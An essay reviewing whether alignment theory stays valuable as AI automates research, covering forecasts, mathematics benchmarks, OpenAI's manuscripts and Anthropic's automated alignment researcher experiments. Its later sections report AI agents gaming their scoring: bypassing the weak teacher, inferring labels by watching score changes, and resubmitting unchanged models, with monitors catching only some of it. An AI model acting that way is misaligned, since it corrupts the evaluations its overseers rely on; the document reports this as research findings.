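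Resolution's founders don't expect to begin with question banks either. They think their early automation will look more like ordinary AI-assisted programming, where people and models take turns adding to one large object, than like the work on Erdős's problems.

### Africa's four kinds of research work

How much any of this is worth depends on which parts of research stay scarce. In March 2026, Africa proposed that five properties determine how soon AI takes over a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well they can specify the task, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. Because these properties tend to go together, he groups tasks into four categories.

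| Category | Example from alignment | Africa's forecast, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical execution | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months, with mathematics perhaps 6 to 12 months behind |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of a debate protocol | AI can do week-long experimental projects by mid-2027 if recent trends hold |
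| C. Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain, and no step change within 18 months |
| D. Conceptual and strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | AI helps at the margins, and takes this over last |

Categories A and B are mostly execution. Category C is close to what framing means here, and category D includes deciding which framed problems are worth working on.

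Africa holds that formalization is the bottleneck. Execution is quickly getting easier, and three of the five agendas he considers explicitly lack the right crisp questions. An AI system can suggest twenty ways to formalize a concern, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures it. If he is right, people who are good at this judgment become more valuable as execution gets easier, which also shapes his advice to grantmakers.

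How long theory will take depends heavily on his figure of "something like 2x". Suppose a project needs twelve months of a theorist's time, half for formalization and half for execution. If AI makes execution instantaneous and formalization twice as fast, the project takes three months, all of it formalization. If AI made formalization ten times as fast, it would take less than three weeks.

Africa has no measurement to support the figure. He calls the quantitative evidence about formalization "Thin!" and asks readers to send him any good benchmarks. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would also like to see curves for tasks without checkable answers, but doesn't know where to find them. He is less confident than Africa that such tasks will stay hard for AI, and doubts that AI progress on them is years behind progress on checkable tasks.

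Africa's 18 months run until September 2027, so his forecast for formalization is still open. His evidence on mathematics is already out of date. In March, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared it saturated. This supports his view that execution is getting easier, perhaps faster than he expected, but it doesn't test formalization, because the model was given problems that were already written.

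He appears to have written the note while at the UK's AI Security Institute, since he cites internal evidence from the institute, and Irving, its former chief scientist, says one of his papers came from there. *David Demitri Africa*, a profile from the research training program MATS, now lists him as a research scientist at Resolution. His conclusion favors the kind of work Resolution does, though he reached it about three months before Resolution launched.

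### How much value is left on a short timeline?

In a reply to Nesov's post, the commenter Charbel-Raphaël objects that short timelines make long-horizon research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. He doesn't derive the number, but even if it is roughly right, theory need not be a substitute for AI labor. Suppose an agenda would be worth 100 if people had decades to work on it. On a short timeline, it might be worth nothing without AI labor and 10 with it. Short timelines would then have cut the agenda's value from 100 to 10, contrary to the title of Nesov's post, but AI labor would still have raised it from nothing to 10.

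Someone deciding what to work on needs to compare that 10 with the value of the alternatives. Charbel-Raphaël points out that every hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on governance or the safety of existing models. If an hour of theory was once worth thirty times as much as an hour of that other work, dividing by ten still leaves it worth three times as much. If it was once worth three times as much, it is now worth less than a third as much. Neither Charbel-Raphaël nor Nesov estimates the ratio, and people who disagree about it could make opposite choices even if they accept the rest of Nesov's argument.

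Charbel-Raphaël also worries that flawed theory could do harm by entrenching bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it. The natural latents proof is a mild example. According to the post introducing *Natural Latents*, the new proof let the paper use the cleaner version without losing generality, but the post later carried a correction. People found the error in about six weeks. Thousands of agents could build a great deal on a false result in that time, though they might also find the mistake sooner.

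Bad definitions are a worse problem than bad proofs. Every theorem about a definition can be correct while the definition misses the original concern, and a proof checker can't detect this. Charbel-Raphaël suggests that it might be better to give future AI less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification. That seems sensible, and so does handing over doubts and failed attempts along with the definitions. The risk of bad definitions makes it harder to defend withholding the theory altogether, because the AI systems would then choose their own direction, which could also be wrong, and people would know less about how to tell whether it was.

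Another risk is that research directions that suit humans don't suit AI. The commenter Mis-Understandings notes that the strategy relies on overlap between what suits each, and calls this reasonable but not certain. An agenda designed around what a few people can hold in their heads may be a poor guide for agents that can try thousands of variations.

Charbel-Raphaël's other objection is that the argument is very convenient for people who already do theory. Another commenter, Haiku, calls it cope. Convenience doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether believing it changes what anyone does. It should, and Nikola Jurkovic, also replying to Nesov, lists some of the changes. Researchers who expect AI agents to finish their work should put more effort into making that work credible to whoever will control the agents, prepare to supervise them, and postpone engineering-heavy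 projects until engineering takes little effort. If a theorist accepts Nesov's argument but changes nothing, Charbel-Raphaël's suspicion is probably justified.

### Who will put AI labor on a theory agenda?

Jurkovic mainly argues that an agenda has no effect unless agents work on it. Either the leaders of an AI company have to assign agents to it, or they have to defer to agents that choose it themselves. If leaders don't respect a line of research, he expects the work on it to have been mostly wasted. He also expects a period when agents are good at execution but poor at managing research, and companies want human experts to supervise them. Theorists without recognized credentials or good relations with the companies are less likely to get those jobs.

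John Wentworth, co-author of the natural latents paper, replied that company leaders are unlikely to matter much, because no company has a large lead and the best models don't stay private for long. If even one leading company keeps selling access, outside researchers can use its models for whatever work they like. Wentworth advises learning to use AI researchers productively instead of trying to convince executives.

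Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else. He expects them to keep a larger share of it for their own projects once AI can automate research, leaving outsiders unable to keep up. He thinks outside work must keep pace with the development of dangerous systems, not just get faster. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all, and noted that several companies have plenty of it.

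Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop offering their best models to the public once the models became very useful for cyberattacks or for running businesses. They might also sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders as far behind the frontier as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Jurkovic seems right that theory gets little support inside the companies. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. In *Reflections on AISI*, he also attributes the narrow range of their safety work to their access to frontier models, cultural preferences and some groupthink. Africa reports that Google DeepMind has had trouble filling theory positions.

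Wentworth seems right that outsiders can still do useful work. His collaborator used frontier models to prove the natural latents theorem, and other people improved it, and no AI company had to adopt the agenda. Outsiders' access to models in 2026 was good enough for a mathematical problem that one person can supervise.

Larger programs are more exposed to the problems that Teixeira and Ruthenis described. Resolution's founders write that some of the most capable models will not be widely available for significant periods after companies develop them. Companies may refuse to share these models with outside organizations that haven't invested heavily in security, or may not be free to decide on their own whether to share them. This is one reason the founders are building a large organization, which can spread the cost of security over many projects.

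They also expect to need a lot of AI labor. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the funder's $160 million grant to Resolution as its largest AI safety grant ever. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. If 60 researchers used AI as heavily as the top tenth of OpenAI's users, at more than $7,000 a day each, they would spend over $100 million a year. At that rate, the unconditional $108 million would last about a year, even without paying salaries.

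Most theorists have much less to spend. In 2025, grants from the Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project can also offer cloud computing and AI model credits. That is more than enough for a person working on one theorem, but even the largest grant wouldn't cover a year of AI labor at the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users.

Organizations outside the AI companies also have to choose what their agents work on. Resolution gives its research directors substantial autonomy over their areas and says its portfolio will depend on who joins. It also has a small budget for grants to others. A theorist with an unpopular agenda no longer depends entirely on AI companies, but still has to run the agents personally or persuade one of the few people who can afford to run many.

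## Could future AI produce the theory itself?

In the garden example, the woman's map of the water pipes became more valuable as the crew of diggers grew. Suppose the crew also brings a pipe detector that can survey the whole garden in ten minutes. The map then saves only ten minutes, however many diggers come. Similarly, theorists who write definitions and problem statements for future AI agents may save only the short time the agents would need to write their own.

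### The case for substitution

Suppose a theorist spends three years working out what it should mean for a weak AI system to supervise a stronger one. Her first two definitions fail, and she proves several theorems about the third. Some years later, someone gives an AI system only the worry she started with. If the system can frame problems as well as she can, it may get through the same failures in a few days. A thousand copies can try different definitions at once and test each one on the systems that people need to align by then, whereas she had to guess what those systems would be like. Her three years of work then save a few days of computing, and on Restrepo's model her work can be worth no more than that saving.

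The argument covers definitions as well as proofs. It requires only that AI systems be about as good at theory as people and much cheaper.

AI companies are planning in this direction. OpenAI expects its automated researcher to do alignment research, and in the later stages of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize, agents propose the research paradigms. If these plans work, AI systems will eventually write most alignment theory, though neither plan implies that today's theory is worthless. The journalist Kevin Roose, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thinks almost nobody is allowing for the possibility that AI models "just keep plowing through every discipline" as they have through mathematics.

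Some people who are betting on human theory accept much of this. Paul Christiano is running the Alignment Research Center (ARC) again, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI "obsoletes our labor". Those goals include automatically explaining why trained models behave as they do. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of losing control of AI from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and that very few other projects offer as much.

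Christiano expects AI to replace theorists eventually, but his case for working now rests on what happens before then. He sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In that situation, he expects AI to speed up research without being able to replace people, and its conceptual work may still be "slop" optimized for short-term performance. If so, AI would substitute for theorists' proofs while the concepts they produce were still scarce. He has no measurement of how long this period would last.

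Christiano also doubts that future researchers will gain much from knowing the systems better. In 2016, before the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), he published a guess at what transformative AI would look like. He thinks it describes 2026 well, and he expects less to change between now and broadly superhuman AI than has changed since 2016. His own judgment that one essay aged well is weak evidence about theory in general. He argues more convincingly that a model that tries to hack into the company Hugging Face for reward need not differ in any conceptually surprising way from one that would try to take over a government. The second could simply be smarter, and if he's right, theorists can already observe the problem they need to think about.

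### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the closest field to alignment theory in which people have measured AI research. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is almost no evidence about whether it can frame a problem itself, because mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers.

Open problems are a harder test because there is no known answer for the model to remember. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures from 652 open problems there. He wanted the hardest and most interesting ones, and each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. It had an offline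 library of mathematics papers and no human help.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. At $300 an attempt, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000, counting the failures. Further attempts with larger budgets and different setups brought Astra's total to five, and all the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

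| Conjecture, roughly | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every subset of *n* whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| A network can need infinitely many colors even if every finite part is very nearly two-colorable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| The sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
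| A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a certain family of network problems | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first of these dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. He had expected both of the conjectures that Astra disproved to be true. But Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without solving any. These scores may understate its mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially when the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks.

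People did nearly all the framing. Erdős and other mathematicians asked the questions, and Bloom decided which were worth including. Contributors to an open library that Google DeepMind maintains had already written 50 of the 68 Lean statements. Adamczewski and Bloom produced the other 18 with an automatic translation pipeline, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem. Translating a clear sentence into Lean is among the most mechanical kinds of framing.

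Some of the problems could mean several things, so Bloom chose the question that best captured the spirit of each. An earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues shows why someone has to make that choice. Their agent worked through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. One problem used the word "density", which has more than one mathematical meaning. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Both results are correct, but they don't settle which question Erdős was asking.

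The 3% score went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's website, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. Anyone who cited Astra's two solutions in September as evidence that hard theoretical problems were safe from AI would have had to revise the argument within weeks.

Problems from a famous list may also be a poor guide to the questions that come up in a theorist's daily work. The First Proof project took its problems from its contributors' current research, and the contributors had already solved each one with a short, unpublished proof. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the answers without knowing who had written them. The systems received at least one passing grade on seven of the ten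 problems. These problems are closer to what an alignment theorist would delegate, though here too a mathematician had noticed that the question was worth asking.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The model produced most of them with one fixed procedure, using about as much computing for each as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. People edited the write-up of one of the exceptions, a result on the Riemann zeta function.

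If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems it posed. The model may have solved more, because the company released only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model still can't solve, which is what a theorist choosing a problem would most like to know.

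Experts found a mistake within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements in others, as Retraction Watch reports. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors among the proofs that aren't in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew few of the 722 papers, but experts hadn't had time to read most of them by then.

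Readers disagree about how usable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Bad writing does far more harm to a definition than to a theorem with a Lean proof. Other researchers can use the theorem without following the argument, but people have to understand a proposed definition of deception before they can tell whether it captures what worries them.

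Who posed the 4,000 problems matters most for the substitution argument, but OpenAI hasn't made that clear and didn't publish its prompts. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model was posing problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

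If the mathematicians are right, the release contains the best evidence so far that AI can frame research problems. But there are less impressive ways to produce them. A simple program could extract specific problems from the last pages of published papers, which often list open questions. It could also take every conjecture that experts believe and ask for a counterexample. Both methods would be useful to alignment theorists, but they don't involve turning a vague concern into a precise question.

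OpenAI's next claims, on October 26, concerned questions people had posed long before. One is that it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the three specialists checking the disproof helped formulate the hypothesis, according to Inc. Russia. The company also claims to have proved, in 1,147 pages, that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

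Hundreds of papers have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the disproof holds up, researchers will have to work out which of those papers' conclusions survive and which questions should replace the rest. Abundant AI research labor can therefore invalidate theory that rests on a wrong guess and also create a need for new framing. Alignment theorists who build on unproved assumptions run the same risk, and might want to have an AI system test those assumptions before they build further.

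### How much framing does a proof contain?

One reading of the evidence so far is that AI can do much of the work of carrying out research, but the ability to frame problems is still scarce. Adamczewski and Bloom specify that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says of his own work that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them."

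The ten results that OpenAI announced in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, fit this reading. The company had Astra work on long-standing open problems. One result was a proof that nonsofic groups, a type of algebraic object, exist, which mathematicians had been unsure of. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved this in their ordinary chat interfaces, and that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. If so, people already had access to models that could have settled whether nonsofic groups exist. But the later proofs came after OpenAI's announcement had given a considerable hint by revealing that they do.

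Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao as saying that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI-powered effort to solve it quickly. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions because others can now so easily get the result first. Alignment theorists should have almost the opposite incentive, since anyone who wants a problem solved more than they want the credit should welcome such an effort.

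People whom the announcements left out may also deserve some of the credit for framing in these results. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Two mathematicians allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas in its September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, but OpenAI denies this. If AI systems do best where people have recently found a promising approach, partial human results are worth more than one would think from the headlines.

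Litt's remark can also support the case for substitution. If finding the right lemma is harder than proving it, a model that settles an open conjecture without help has done some of the harder part. Nobody gave Astra any lemmas in Epoch AI's tests, and it found three distinct arguments against the coloring conjecture in six attempts. Choosing which branch of mathematics to use on a problem is also a kind of framing. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems.

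Astra's solution to Erdős's 1931 problem shows both AI's ability to set up a problem and the limits of that ability. Astra set up the problem well enough to solve it, using linear algebra to build a counterexample out of matrices. But while trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural and easier to think with.

So AI can already do some framing when someone has fixed the target. The model can then judge an idea, such as a lemma, by whether it helps prove the theorem. When ARC posed the diamond problem, there was no theorem to prove. A model that started from the same worry could have formalized a harmless kind of inaccuracy and proved many theorems about it, without any sign that it had chosen badly.

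Perhaps AI companies can train this kind of judgment too. A developer could reward a model for questions whose answers other researchers go on to use, or for definitions that survive a determined search for counterexamples. Mathematics has a long record of which conjectures turned out to matter. Irving doubts that AI progress on uncheckable tasks is years behind, which fits this view better than Africa's forecast of a twofold gain in formalization.

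Alignment theory is a worse place to try this. The field is young, few of its definitions have been seriously tested, and the most important test may come too late to learn from. If a developer rewards a model for definitions that experts like, and the experts share a blind spot, the model's definitions will have the same flaw, and the model will also have learned to defend them persuasively. The result would be a more polished version of the slop that Christiano expects.

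The lack of good feedback isn't a permanent barrier, though, because human theorists lack it too. They develop a sense of what matters from a small literature and their mentors' opinions. A model that has read the same work and practiced a million times as much on related problems might well match them. The lack of good feedback is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will suddenly become far better than people at framing problems than to doubt that it will become as good.

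### Closer to alignment

AI agents have had weaker results in research on AI models, which is messier than mathematics. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. People had chosen the questions here too, so even with a good question, the agents couldn't produce an answer that the people who knew it best would accept. This evidence is limited because there were only two cases, newer models have surpassed the one the agents used, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own approach.

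In alignment theory, the natural latents theorem is a clear case of AI settling a question, but there too people had first stated the problem and tried to solve it. Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and its researchers already rely on them extensively. To automate its work as quickly as possible, ARC is looking for an automation lead who will build better tools, make its use of AI more systematic and secure access to models and computing power. It also plans to hire more researchers. ARC is therefore acting as if AI labor and theorists are complements for now, even though its director expects AI to eventually make both him and the theorists redundant.

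ARC's agenda is unusually well suited to AI-produced theory because it has a demanding and fairly exact standard for explanations. An explanation of a model must predict the model's behavior with less computation than sampling. Christiano says ARC can't yet meet that standard for even the simplest networks, including a set of tiny models called AlgZoo. A commenter on his post claims to have explained the AlgZoo models with a tool that computes their accuracy directly from their internal numbers, and posted a summary written by Claude Fable. Other readers can't check the claim because the code is private. If they had the code, they could compare the tool's accuracy and computation with those of sampling. A claim to have explained a model's "values" would be much harder to test.

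This suggests that theory done inside a well-specified program is the most exposed to substitution. Once ARC has said what an explanation must achieve, AI systems can propose their own definitions and lemmas and find out which ones work. Theorists who do this work may soon have a lot of competition. Setting the standard is less exposed, because nothing inside the program shows whether meeting it would make AI systems safer.

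Another commenter on the post argues that the whole difficulty lies in the standard. A model's internal numbers determine what it computes, but not which parts of the computation matter to the people it serves. The same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what someone wanted and knew, and mathematics about the model can't supply those facts. Christiano accepts that some of this philosophical work remains, but he thinks finding explanations at all is probably the bigger bottleneck. The objection doesn't obviously favor human theorists, because they also have to find out what people want, and an AI system could interview far more people than they can.

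AI systems have already written alignment problems in bulk. Math for AI Safety, a public collection for mathematicians, grew out of more than 100 pages of open problems, in eight research agendas, that Claude and GPT generated while the collection's founder was writing a survey. The length shows only that AI can produce such problems easily. To judge whether AI can frame alignment problems, we would want to see which ones mathematicians choose to work on and whether anyone finds a use for the answers.

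### What would show that AI can frame alignment problems?

First Proof's design could be adapted to test whether AI can turn a vague concern into a precise question. Theorists who have recently framed a problem but not published it would write down the concern they began with. AI systems would receive that concern and the existing literature and propose questions of their own. Referees would then compare these with the theorists' questions without knowing which came from the AI. Famous problems such as the diamond wouldn't work, because they are in the models' training data.

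The referees' preferences wouldn't be enough, since good judgment about alignment problems is what is in doubt. The organizers would also need to come back after a year and count the questions that had led to results, such as a counterexample that ruled out a proposed method or a change in how a company tests its models. They should also publish every question the AI systems proposed, not only the best ones. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announced AI solutions are "a numerator without a denominator", and a list of ten brilliant AI-written questions would have the same flaw.

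AI could replace theorists at framing problems even with a low success rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 problem statements, of which 20 are good, and a theorist needs 100 hours to come up with a good one herself. If she can judge each statement in 15 minutes, she gets through the list in 250 hours, or 12.5 hours per good problem. The model would then make her eight times as productive and most of her old skill at framing problems unnecessary. If judging a statement takes ten hours, each good problem takes 500 hours, and she would do better to come up with problems herself. These numbers are invented, but a study could measure the judging time cheaply by giving theorists a mixed list of old problems from an unfamiliar area and timing how long they take to pick out the ones that later proved important.

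OpenAI could provide some evidence now by saying who wrote its 4,000 problems. If the model wrote many of them, and outside mathematicians think those were worth asking, then the ability to frame good problems in mathematics is less scarce than it looks. That wouldn't settle whether the same is true in alignment, where people are worse at recognizing a good question.

A more convincing result would start from real failures. Someone could give an AI system records of how current models have misbehaved and ask it for a new definition of what went wrong, along with a test based on that definition. If the test detected misbehavior in the next generation of models that every existing test had missed, this would show, without relying on a referee's taste, that the system had framed an alignment problem. One success could be luck, but if it happened several times, with no theorist choosing among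 the definitions, a funder would have good reason to stop paying people to write that kind of definition.

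## Do automated alignment researchers still need human direction?

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran two experiments with *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human help. In both experiments, some agents were given a direction to start from and others had to find their own. Being given a direction helped a lot in the April experiment but made no measurable difference in the August one.

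Both experiments tested how well agents execute research. People had already defined the problems and built the tests that scored the answers, so the agents could always measure their progress.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. A good training method teaches the strong model the task without teaching it the weak model's mistakes.

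The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student's accuracy is 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is 79.4%.

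The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings. They reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents weren't obviously cheaper than the people. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that human researchers received in the August experiment. The agents got a much better result for a similar sum. But the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their scores without limit.

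The 0.97 also overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could check their scores without limit and keep whatever did well on the test data by chance. Results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to math problems and 0.47 at judging code, where the human result was about half that. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse.

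The team also tried one method in Anthropic's production training, on Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results "vanished in production", which is a little strong for a trial of one method, especially since Wen and colleagues suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. Anthropic's summary calls the method they tried the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up describes it as one that had scored 0.78.

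The agents also cheated. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, bypassing the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating.

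### What a vague suggestion was worth

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as to use interpretability tools or to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no suggestions and soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. This team progressed more slowly and finished with a score of a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

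On those figures, the team without direction achieved about three-fifths of the directed team's improvement over the human result. The direction was a short list of suggestions that probably took little time to write. Wen and colleagues report only one team of each kind, so a second pair might have shown a different gap.

More detailed direction seemed to hurt the agents' performance. They did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed workflow, with set stages for planning, coding and testing, also held them back. These findings come from development runs, and they don't show how the agents would have done with a human expert's ideas.

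### Thirty ideas from human researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested expert ideas directly. It covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

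Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

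The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because it could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

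For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

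Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them. An agent whose first attempt scored zero could find out why and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward.

The ideas for reducing deception show how much this may matter. The best human idea and the best AAR method were both to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added matched examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything. It closed 82% of the gap. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* puts the human result at 20%. Some of that difference may come from the details, but nobody knows what the humans would have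 scored after a few rounds of testing.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The $4 covers the model but not the GPUs, which is one reason it is lower than April's $22. If all five agents ran for the full 6.4 hours, beating the best human idea cost about $128 in model use, plus the GPUs. A single human proposal cost up to $1,200. At those prices, it makes little sense to pay people to write untested training recipes for failures that already have good benchmarks.

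Chen and colleagues also used a setup closer to production training than the April team had. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was further behind than the seven points suggest, because it was optimizing for this audit, while Anthropic's training also has to deal with failures outside the ten.

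A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. The true rate may be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested whether leading models could find the exact commands where an agent had cheated, in transcripts often over a million characters long. Even the best model missed many of them. The August monitor had the easier task of deciding whether a transcript contained any cheating, but it probably missed some too.

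### Why did direction help in one experiment and not the other?

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of human direction by launching 30 runs that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas. The two groups reached similar scores.

| | Wen and colleagues, April | Chen and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
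| Task | Learning from a weak teacher | Reducing seven known failures |
| Direction given | A vague suggestion, different for each agent | A detailed human proposal to implement first |
| Starting knowledge | Background notes and code for published methods | A survey of the literature, with or without direction |
| Comparison | One team of nine against another | 30 runs against 30 |
| Effect of direction | Faster progress and a higher final score | No measurable difference |

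The most likely explanation is that "direction" meant different things in April and August. In April, nine agents each got a different area to explore and worked out the details themselves. In August, a whole team got one detailed recipe and was told to implement it faithfully before changing it. Agents could abandon the recipe after a fair try, so a bad idea wasted some of their time, while a good one gave them a start they could soon have found on their own. April's development runs also suggest that specific ideas are less useful than vague ones.

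Chen and colleagues made one comparison closer to April's. They ran seven teams of five agents on jailbreaks, giving each agent in a team a different human idea. These teams did no better than teams that shared one idea or had none. They started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods, and most agents ended up using the same family of techniques. April's directed agents kept exploring different approaches for much longer. It's unclear whether this was because of the vagueness of their suggestions, the older model or the task.

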